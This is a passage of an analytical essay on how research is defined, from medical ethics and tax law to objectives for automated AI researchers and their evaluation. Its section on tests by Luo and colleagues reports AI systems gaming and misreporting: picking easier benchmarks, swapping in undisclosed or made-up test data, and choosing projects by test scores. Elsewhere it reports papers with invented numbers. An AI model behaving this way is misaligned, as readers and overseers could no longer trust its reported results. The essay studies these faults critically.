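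OHRP answered that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist. In a statement quoted in Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, it said that the protections apply when institutions plan research on whether such measures work. OHRP (2008) closed the case in February 2008. By then, the hospitals were using the checklist and collecting data for clinical reasons, and they sent Hopkins only data that did not identify patients. OHRP agreed that Hopkins was no longer engaged in human subjects research, although a nurse could have used the checklist in exactly the same way when the work did count as research.

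The Frascati criteria give a similar answer. The original study aimed at a new finding, had a grant and a plan, could have failed, and produced results that other hospitals could try to reproduce. Later use of the checklist was routine health care. Hospitals that kept counting infections to monitor their own units were not collecting the data for R&D.

Tax law would probably have given a different answer, even about the original study. Suppose a British company had run the programme in its own hospitals. Doctors already had good evidence for the five steps, but they didn't know whether training, a checklist and bolder nurses would get staff to follow them every time. That is mostly a question about how people behave in organisations, which the guidelines exclude as social science. The OECD explicitly includes research on organisations. In the United States, the tax credit excludes research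 to the extent that a grant pays for it, whatever its subject.

| Definition | Decision it serves | Original study | Later routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Whether to protect people as research subjects | Research | Not research |
| Frascati Manual | Whether to count the spending as R&D | Research | Not research |
| British tax guidelines | Whether to give a company tax relief | Probably not R&D | Not R&D |
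| American research credit | Whether to give a company tax relief | Excluded as far as a grant paid for it | Not qualifying research |

As Blunt argued about courts and physicists, such verdicts don't contradict each other, because each one settles a different decision.

A definition can still work badly for the decision it was written to guide. OHRP seems to have been right that the original programme was research in the Common Rule's sense, because nobody knew beforehand how well it would work. When English hospitals later ran a similar programme, their infection rates also fell, but no faster after staff were trained than before, so other changes may have caused much of the fall. Whether the programme worked therefore needed careful study.

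But the Common Rule exists to protect people, and counting infections adds no danger for patients whose doctors wash their hands. OHRP largely conceded this in its closing letter, saying that the original study would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of informed consent. The study did meet the definition of research, because it was an attempt to learn something general, but meeting the definition was a poor guide to how much protection the patients needed.

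## Definitions of research written for machines

Officials can use their judgment when a definition of research gives an odd result. An automated researcher is an AI system meant to carry out research with little or no human direction, so its designer has to make more of the decisions in advance. The system needs an instruction, a stopping point and a test of success, and choosing each one requires assuming something about what research is.

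In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a program of the same name that searches datasets for patterns. They built it from language models that propose hypotheses, write code to test them and review the results. They tell one of the models that it is "a curious researcher who is interested in open-ended research" and ask it for a creative and interesting experiment. In their experiments, the program stops after 500 hypotheses, and a hypothesis counts as a success if its result surprises the model. Only this test of success comes close to a definition of research. The instruction leaves the meaning of "research" to whatever the model learned from its training text, and the limit of 500 is a budget that doesn't mark the point where a dataset is exhausted.

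Designers of laboratory robots faced the problem earlier. In *Automating Science*, King, Schuler Costa and colleagues report that building a robot scientist forced them to make engineering decisions about old philosophical questions, such as what makes a statement true. Their robot Adam studied yeast, and a typical hypothesis was that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. Nobody can see this directly, so the designers had Adam deduce from each hypothesis whether the yeast should grow under certain conditions, then try to grow it. They saw no practical difference between rival theories of truth, but they had to decide what would count as a test.

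### New knowledge for a society

Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, considers a unified definition of research infeasible and compares three existing ones. The first, from the handbook *The Craft of Research*, is that research happens "whenever we gather information to answer a question that solves a problem". This covers a mechanic diagnosing a fault, but also anyone who looks up a train time. The Frascati Manual's stricter criteria exclude ordinary fault-finding. The third definition describes science as processes that maximise the evidence for "a generative model of the sensed and measured world". Such a model assigns probabilities to possible observations, and the evidence for it is the probability it gave to what people actually observed. This definition suits physics better than pure mathematics, because prime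 numbers can't be sensed or measured. Critics of the theory behind it have also pointed out that a creature could predict its sensations very well by staying in a dark room.

Takagi thinks that none of the three is entirely wrong and none is final. As a working definition he takes research to be attempts to produce new knowledge "for certain society". The word "attempts" allows failed research to count. He then goes from knowledge to belief in three steps:

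1. Knowledge is, roughly, justified true belief. Many philosophers doubt that this is sufficient, because someone who glances at a stopped clock may happen to read the right time.
2. If knowledge is a kind of belief, then producing knowledge means forming a belief about a new proposition and revising it as the justification changes.
3. In research, the justification has to be of a kind that tends to lead to the truth.

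The second step makes the definition easier to program, because a computer can store and update a degree of belief. But the definition no longer requires beliefs to be true, which people and programs can check only by looking for more justification. The step also makes research seem very common, since even a traveller reading a departures board revises her beliefs for good reasons. Only the word "new" excludes her, and what counts as new varies from person to person.

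Takagi's most useful point is that a research program should look for what is unknown to human society, not just to itself. A program that had never encountered Kepler's laws might work them out from planetary data. Its beliefs would change a great deal, but people would learn nothing new about planets. Takagi suggests that the program consult collections of research papers instead of its own memory. It would also have to judge whether each paper had justified its claims, because an unsupported claim in print isn't yet knowledge.

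It can be hard to say what a society knows. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, to unusually viscous blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. No paper had connected the two findings, and he suggested that fish oil might help patients. It seems better to say that a result is unknown until somebody has drawn the conclusion, because if a society already knew whatever follows from its publications, Swanson's suggestion would hardly have been new, and neither would any theorem that follows from published axioms. But Cavendish had drawn the right conclusion about electric charge more than ten years before Coulomb announced it, so Coulomb's law was new to society only if one man's private knowledge doesn't count.

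Swanson's case also helps answer an objection discussed by King and colleagues, that a robot's discovery isn't new because it was implicit in how the designers set up the problem. They reply that the robot learns from observing the world and not only by deduction. One could also reply that much new mathematics was implicit in the axioms.

The mechanic passes Takagi's test because nobody knew why this car stalls until she found out. Someone who counted the leaves on a tree would also pass. Takagi treats the value of a question separately and mentions one checklist by which a good question is feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. He also warns against giving a system a single objective, because it may then ignore a better question that turns up along the way. The Alvarez team measured iridium to find out how long a layer of clay had taken to form. A program with only that goal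 might have recorded the strange reading as a failure without investigating whether an asteroid had caused it. Takagi suggests using several objectives or one broad goal instead, but the program would then have to compare the value of different questions, and he leaves open how it could do so.

### Experiments, proofs and chronicles

Ross King, one of Adam's creators, puts more emphasis on experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) defines an AI Scientist as an agent that does experiments to find out about the world and builds models to predict and explain the results. He doesn't count AlphaFold, even though it predicts the shapes of proteins well, because people choose its problem and it doesn't form explanatory hypotheses or design experiments.

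King accepts that the definition excludes pure mathematics. He describes how an OpenAI model in 2026 disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had thought that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. King calls this a key milestone but insists that an AI mathematician is not an AI Scientist, because a proof can't establish that a mathematical model describes the physical world. That difference between mathematics and physics is no reason to deny that the model did research. King's account of a good scientific question is broader than his definition, since it allows an answer by "observation, experiment or proof".

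History also fails a literal reading of the definition, because nobody can repeat a siege. Most of astronomy and palaeontology would fail for the same reason, and King later says that a general AI Scientist must also handle observation, such as by scheduling telescopes or choosing where to dig. If observation counts, the historian has a good case that her work meets the definition. She has to allow for chronicles that didn't survive, much as an astronomer allows for stars too faint to detect. She can use her date for the end of the siege to predict what a third chronicle would contain, and the date may explain why the first two differ.

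The mechanic needs no such help, because she experiments on a real engine and uses her model of the fault to predict and explain what the engine does. King's fuller description requires scientific knowledge and scientific hypotheses. That might exclude her, but only if we already know which knowledge is scientific.

King also gives a stopping rule. Let *H* be a set of hypotheses with their probabilities, and let *c*(*e*) be the cost of an experiment *e* with possible outcomes *o*. The lowest expected cost of settling the question is

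V(*H*) = min over *e* of [*c*(*e*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *e*, *H*) × V(*H* after *o*)]

The work stops, and the cost V is zero, when the remaining hypotheses "no longer need to be distinguished". Suppose the mechanic assigns a probability of 1/2 to a faulty ignition coil and 1/4 each to a faulty fuel pump and a faulty sensor. She can check the coil in 10 minutes and the pump in 20, but she can identify a faulty sensor only by ruling out the other two. If she starts with the coil, the expected time is 10 + 1/2 × 20 = 20 minutes. If she starts with the pump, it is 20 + 3/4 × 10 = 27.5 minutes, so she should start with the coil.

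But if the pump and the sensor come as one unit, she can stop after checking the coil, because she would replace the same unit either way. An engineer at the factory who wants to know which part is badly made would have to continue. The formula therefore works only after somebody has said what the answer is for. It also doesn't guarantee that the right answer is on the list. An astronomer in 1860 who considered only different orbits for Vulcan could have eliminated all but one and still been wrong. King similarly says that the models available in scientific discovery are usually provisional approximations.

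### Understanding without exact calculation

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn the aims of science into objectives that a computer can calculate and that apply to both people and machines. These aims include understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty. Krenn and Champion would not be satisfied with correct prediction alone. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would gladly use it but would still want to understand how it made its predictions.

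They take their definition of understanding from the Dutch philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who proposed two linked criteria in 2005. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. The criterion describes something people can do, so others can test for it. But an astrologer can reason fluently from a false theory. De Regt's 2017 book also requires an explanation to fit the evidence.

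De Regt's idea influenced the design of Theseus, a program for inventing experiments with light. Earlier programs had produced designs that physicists needed weeks or months to understand. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, instead represent an experiment as a graph. Each point is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a pair of photons that may appear in the two paths it joins. The colours of a line stand for a property such as polarisation, and a number called its weight determines how much the pair contributes to the result. The program then works as follows:

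1. It starts with every possible line. For six paths and three colours there are 15 pairs of paths and 9 colour combinations, which makes 135 lines.
2. It adjusts the weights ω to minimise (1 − F) + α|ω|. F, the fidelity, measures how close the experiment comes to the desired quantum state, with 1 as a perfect match. The other term penalises large weights.
3. If F exceeds 0.95 and the weights are small enough, it deletes a line and adjusts the rest again.
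4. It repeats this until it can find no smaller graph that works.

One target was a state of six photons that all have the same colour, with three colours equally likely. Earlier work had shown that this kind of experiment can't produce the state perfectly. Theseus found a small graph that gives each of the three wanted results an amplitude of ω and a single unwanted result an amplitude of ω³. Probabilities go with the squares of amplitudes, so the fidelity is

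3ω² ÷ (3ω² + ω⁶) = 1 ÷ (1 + ω⁴/3)

This is 75% with ω = 1 and about 98% with ω = 1/2, although the wanted results then occur only a quarter as often. Krenn and colleagues saw why the trick worked and extended it to more photons and more colours without further computation, as de Regt's criterion requires. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes a successor that also designs measurements and communication protocols.

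The physicists gained the understanding, though, not Theseus. The quantity that Theseus minimises doesn't include understanding. The program looks for accurate experiments whose graphs have few lines, because its designers rightly expected people to find small graphs easier to grasp. Krenn and Champion admit that the phrase "without performing exact calculations" is hard to apply to AI programs. They would rather test whether a machine can teach a person what it has found, but nobody could run that test on a large scale.

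A design can work without being small or clear. Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than those in existing plans. They can calculate that the designs work, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why.

### Measuring surprise

Surprise is easier to calculate than understanding. Krenn and Champion describe two measures that computer scientists often use. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable an observation was, and Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes one's beliefs. In bits, the surprisal of an observation *x* is −log₂ P(*x*). Bayesian surprise is a sum over the competing hypotheses:

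Σ (new probability) × log₂ (new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose a physicist thinks two hypotheses equally likely, and an experiment moves her to 90% for one and 10% for the other. Her Bayesian surprise is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

Now suppose the physicist tosses a coin 20 times, knowing that it is fair. Any particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, so its surprisal is 20 bits. Her Bayesian surprise is zero, because she was certain beforehand that the coin was fair and still is. A program that sought high surprisal could toss coins for ever without learning anything. Bayesian surprise is therefore the better measure for research, even though the experiment she learned from scores only 0.53 bits.

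But Bayesian surprise doesn't depend on whether the new belief is true. Suppose a faulty detector caused the physicist's result, and when she finds the fault she returns to even odds. This change has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.74 bits, which brings her total to 1.27 bits even though she is back where she started. A program that maximised this total might score higher with careless experiments than with careful ones. Krenn and Champion raise a similar worry about automated rules for doing science. They call it Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target.

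To calculate Bayesian surprise, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis by asking it repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the experiment's results. If it answers "true" 3 times out of 10 before and 9 times out of 10 after, their formulas put its average belief at 4/12 (33%) and then 13/22 (59%). They count a surprise only if the average crosses 50%, so a move from 51% to 49% counts but one from 95% to 55% doesn't.

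These are the model's surprises, so Takagi's question of whose ignorance counts applies here too. People with advanced degrees also found about two-thirds of them surprising. The number of surprises also depends on when the model's beliefs are measured. The original program compared each result with what the model believed before the search began, so it could count much the same finding as a surprise many times. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before measuring its beliefs, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%.

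### Novelty and interest

Novelty is harder to define because it has no agreed formula. Some researchers count the bits needed to describe a new finding under the current model, and by that standard the 20 coin tosses are very novel. Others measure how far an idea lies from known ideas on a computer's map of concepts, or look for pairs of concepts that nobody has connected. Swanson's idea about fish oil would score well on the last test, but so would countless pairs that nobody has connected because they are unrelated. Krenn and Champion also note that a tiny change can have large consequences. Semmelweis asked students to wash their hands in a different liquid, and any measure of distance would probably place that idea close to ordinary washing.

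A measure of novelty works better when combined with a measure of usefulness. In 2013 IBM's Chef Watson project scored recipes both for how much they would shift the general distribution of recipes and for how pleasant they were likely to taste, and chefs judged many of the results to be new and good. IBM could do this because it had large datasets on which flavours people enjoy, but science has nothing quite like them. Krenn's group has collected research leaders' ratings of more than four thousand AI-generated research ideas, but still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

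### What each definition leaves out

| Definition or aim | Good work it leaves out | Other work it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge for a society | A clearer explanation of a known result | A count of the leaves on one tree |
| Experiments and explanatory models | A proof about prime numbers | The search for a fault in one car |
| Bayesian surprise | A careful test that confirms what everyone expected | A faulty measurement that changes people's minds |
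| De Regt and Dieks's criteria of 2005 | Detector designs that work for reasons nobody can see | Astrology, whose rules are easy to reason with |

Bayesian surprise also applies oddly to mathematics, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so no proof could surprise her. Real mathematicians are often surprised, because they haven't worked out everything that follows from what they believe.

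A designer could combine several aims to cover the gaps, but the aims can conflict. The detector designs count as new knowledge under Takagi's definition but as a failure under de Regt's. Adding up scores would require weights, as it did for the lists of features that philosophers use to define science, and King doubts that a single number can represent the consequences of an experiment. Producing one would also mean deciding how many bits of surprise equal a gain in understanding, which nobody yet has a unit to measure.

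## What automated researchers produce under a partial definition

Nobody has a formula for good research, so designers give automated researchers a target that captures part of what makes research good, and the results depend heavily on which part the designers choose. Some of the most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics, where the target is exact.

### Proofs that a computer can check

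Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The computer rejects the proof if any step fails, so a program that searches for proofs gets a definite result on every attempt and can't succeed just by sounding convincing.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with versions in Lean, of a statement called VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, they are

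determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with *n* rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of *n*! terms, which for 20 rows is more than two billion billion. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes roughly *n*³ steps, or about 8,000 for 20 rows. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

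The checker verifies these proofs, so readers can know they are correct without trusting the companies or waiting for a referee. But it only establishes that each proof proves its formal statement, so someone still has to read that statement and confirm that it matches what specialists mean by VP ≠ VNP. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

The proof checker Lean accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is important or as trivial as 48,271 × 9,973 = 481,406,683. A program could produce a million theorems like this in an afternoon, and many would be new to society because nobody has worked them out. In a November post titled *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem that VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". He could judge its importance because people in his field had spent decades finding out what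 the question was connected to.

The checker also does not measure how clear a proof is. In October OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By the checker's standard these added nothing, because the result was already proved. Mathematicians value simpler proofs because they can follow the arguments and reuse the ideas.

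Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, if necessary with a machine-checkable proof, but never explains its answers. People would still have to decide what to ask. Heidari and Mohseni argue that even a good enough AI couldn't take over that decision by predicting what people would want to know, just as someone who could predict an election perfectly couldn't replace it by announcing the winner. The comparison suits medical research, where the public pays for the work and lives with the results. It is weaker for pure mathematics, where a small number of specialists mostly decide what matters and a program might learn their taste from the problems they work on, though it would still be learning what to pursue from people's choices.

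### Programs that write whole papers

No checker covers everything that makes a research paper good. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana announced the AI Scientist, a program that generates ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it independently, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They asked it for ways to make a film-recommendation program use less energy, and supplied working code, 100,000 film ratings and two starting ideas, to which it added ten more.

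Sakana's AI Scientist counted an idea as novel if a few keyword searches turned up no clear match, and all twelve ideas passed. One was micro-batching, a well-known technique for training a model on a few examples at a time. Another was a method that Beel and colleagues had supplied, although papers on it already existed under the same name. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers with a median of five references each, and four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper described its algorithm as energy-saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although the program used more memory. Each paper cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work.

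The novelty test is the clearest example of how a partial definition goes wrong. It replaced "nobody has done this" with "the search found nothing", a condition that a poor search meets more easily than a good one. The coding errors, by contrast, occurred because GPT-4o wasn't very good at coding.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for subtler faults in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training text. The systems had to develop a method for telling which strings of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". Luo and colleagues then ran four tests.

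1. **Choosing benchmarks.** A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing methods. The systems had to choose four out of twenty, which ranged from easy to extremely hard. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever the order. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly until it could see the best previous score on each benchmark. Then the share of easy ones rose from 18% to 47%.
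2. **Using the test data honestly.** Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported scores of 97% or more in four of its twenty runs. It hadn't trained on the test data. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, and the papers didn't always mention this.
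3. **Choosing a measure of success.** The systems could use two equally good measures, one of which Luo and colleagues had arranged to look worse. Neither system systematically picked the flattering one. But Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs that listed it first, and usually reported both when the other came first. The AI Scientist sometimes used a different measure altogether.
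4. **Choosing which result to report.** Researchers are supposed to choose a method by its results on other data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the best earlier results now had the worst test score. The AI Scientist had picked the project with the best earlier results 82% of the time, and this fell to 31.5%. It now picked the project with the worst earlier results 49% of the time, up from zero.

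The last result follows from the design, because the part of the program that chose a winner had access to the test scores. A project can get the top test score by luck, just as one of twenty trials of a useless drug can look like a success.

The first four faults in the table are from Beel and colleagues' evaluation, and the other four are from the tests by Luo and colleagues.

| Fault | Feature of research it imitates | Feature it omits |
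|---|---|---|
| Known ideas labelled as novel | A search of the literature | Knowledge of the field |
| A handful of mostly old references | Connection with earlier work | Use of that work |
| Wrong or invented numbers | Measured results | A measurement behind each number |
| A saving of one second presented as a success | An improvement on earlier methods | A check that the difference is real and matters |
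| Benchmarks chosen by position or ease | Testing against a common standard | A reason for choosing that standard |
| Undisclosed samples and made-up data | An experiment | A description that others could rely on |
| Measures chosen by their place in a list | Exact measurement | A link between the measure and the question |
| Projects chosen by their test scores | A final check | A check that could count against the choice |

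The middle column partly resembles Oreskes's facsimile science, but there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. The systems produced what their designers had asked for or rewarded, which did not include anything in the last column.

These faults are hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them in sets of projects, half of which had the fault in question. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also saw the code and logs. A human expert might have done better, and Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, the result supports their recommendation that journals ask for the logs. A program can easily keep a complete record of every abandoned attempt, which human scientists rarely have.

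### A limit on papers

Papers that take little effort to produce add work for the people who sort them. Researchers use the server arXiv to share papers before a journal has reviewed them. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

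arXiv's submission limit is a decision about what counts as a contribution, but arXiv made it without defining the term. It left submitters to decide which of their papers deserved a place. This has some merit, because someone with ten papers probably knows which are weak. But the limit ignores quality, so a researcher can submit two bad papers but not three good ones.

arXiv's author cap also limits submissions per person, not the total. In October submissions rose to 42,152, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. At two papers each, as few as 21,076 people could have submitted that many. arXiv could have set a stricter standard for content instead, but moderators would have had to apply it to about forty thousand papers a month.

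A stricter standard would have affected human work too. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, suggest that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine what is already thinkable, which AI does well. If they are right, "thin papers of narrow scope" describes much ordinary research. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that the number of papers may stop reflecting scientific progress, because researchers' reputations and funding depend on papers. People were using paper counts as a proxy for progress long before programs could write papers for $6.

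### Tasks that are hard to score

Better models have removed some of the faults in the table. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the main questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that predicts from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

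The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. When an experiment contradicted an attractive claim, the agents dropped the claim.

The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which its grader called "a huge leap". Automated reviews had identified many of the weaknesses the graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continued the same research.

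The study is small, and its graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that a machine had written the papers. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave similar results. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may be out of date. Still, the study shows that a paper can be honest and well engineered and make little progress on its question.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has found a similar difference on a larger scale. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, this horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in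 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure.

METR also tried tasks without checkable answers. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful, but newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Presumably a design can reach the minimum standard without METR wanting to use it.

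Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite the two rejected papers as first evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. There is good evidence of a gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. METR measures progress on checkable tasks in hours and progress on designing tests in grades such as "borderline above the bar". Both have risen, but there is no common unit for comparing the increases.

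### Learning research from examples

One response is that designers shouldn't try to define research at all. Hardly any scientists learned to do research from a definition. Students repeat classic experiments, join a laboratory, copy its older members and gradually learn which ideas their supervisor thinks are bad. Heidari and Mohseni cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that science depends partly on skills that nobody can fully write down. Wittgenstein pointed out that people learn the word "game" from examples too. A language model is trained on far more papers than any student has read, so perhaps it can learn to do research in the same way.

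Automated researchers have clearly picked up a lot about what makes research good. Nobody gave the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study a definition of a good hypothesis, yet the graders said the agents' first ideas were similar to their own. The reviewing programs also recognised weak arguments and hand-picked examples.

The main reply is that training needs a test even if it doesn't need a definition. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many attempts at a task, and training makes its high-scoring behaviour more likely, so somebody has to choose how the attempts are scored. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. It cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up in the same way.

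Learning from examples also involves a test, because developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, which rewards it for writing what a paper would probably say. But papers leave out most failed attempts, and a student in a laboratory learns a great deal from watching those. One of the AI Scientist's outputs looked like a paper but lacked the research, and it contained the words "Conclusions Here" where the conclusions should have been.

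Somebody has to accept or reject the work. A supervisor does this for a student, usually without a definition, so the defenders of learning from examples are right that the test can be a person's judgment. Their harder task is to show that a program can learn that judgment too, because a person can't score every attempt in a long training run.

The evidence on whether automated reviewers can recognise good research is mixed. The AI Scientist's reviewer rejected all seven papers that Beel and colleagues had the system write, which was fair. But it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, and human reviewers had rejected the one it accepted. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. They point out that this can't show whether it recognised quality, since a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced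 the same result.

METR (2026) tested this kind of judgment more directly in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, using a collection of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. According to Newsroom America, models asked to score philosophical arguments performed worse than humans.

A designer needs a test for telling good work from bad, but doesn't need a definition of research. If the designer trains a program on that test, the test becomes the program's working definition of research, even if nobody intended it.

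### One request, three specifications

A designer can specify a task as a narrow question with a way to check the answer, as a list of criteria, or as work for experts to judge. Suppose beekeepers in one region lose 30% of their hives every winter and ask an automated researcher to find out why.

A narrow version of the request is to predict, from records up to October, which of 1,000 hives will be dead in April. Anyone can check the answer by counting. A program that always predicts "alive" is right 70% of the time, so the designer asks for 90%. The program reaches 90% by predicting that light hives will die. This is useful to beekeepers, who can feed a light hive, but it doesn't explain what is killing the bees, which may also be what makes the hives light.

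A better narrow question is whether treating hives against mites in August reduces winter deaths. Suppose beekeepers treat 200 of 400 hives, chosen at random, and 30 of the treated hives die compared with 60 of the untreated ones. If the treatment did nothing, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand trials. The check makes the result easy to judge. But the result answers a large part of the original question only because someone had already used their judgment to suspect mites and choose this question.

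The designer could use a list of criteria instead. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) proposes five for automated research: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (a traceable record of where each claim came from). Suppose the program writes two reports, one with mites as the cause and one with the pollen of an ornamental shrub. A scoring program then gives each report up to ten points on each criterion.

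| Criterion | Mites | Shrub pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2 | 10 |
| Validity | 9 | 5 |
| Impact | 8 | 8 |
| Reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Provenance | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **37** | **39** |

The shrub report gets the highest total because nobody has blamed the shrub before. The obvious mistake is adding the points, and the designer can correct it by rejecting any report that scores below seven for validity. But the result then depends on who decides that the shrub report deserves a five. If a language model decides, the program may learn to write reports that sound more valid. The list is more useful for ruling reports out. For example, the designer can immediately reject a report that has no record of where its data came from.

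The last option is to give both reports, with their logs, to biologists who have spent years studying the same deaths. They might notice that the shrub grows mostly in warm valleys, where mites also breed for longer, so the pollen could be harmless. The list of criteria doesn't cover this possibility. Kirgis and colleagues graded their agents with this kind of expert review, which can catch faults that nobody thought of in advance.

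Expert review is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because a proper review takes an expert days. If a program had to learn from 10,000 reviewed attempts and each review took two days, a single expert would need almost ninety years of working days to review them all.

Conference reviewers are faster but less dependable. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on about 25, then each rejects about 12 of the papers the other accepts, or about half.

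A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and mentioning only the successes. If each paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one of twenty is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sakana submitted three papers by the second AI Scientist to a 2025 workshop, and it did disclose that number. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

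Kirgis and colleagues regard automatic checks, blind review and grading by the original authors as complementary, and the beekeepers could combine methods too. Biologists would choose the question about mites, the program would plan the trial and analyse the counts, a list of criteria would remove reports without proper records, and the biologists would read the rest. The shrub report might well reach them, and they would then have to decide whether to run a second trial, which would take another winter.
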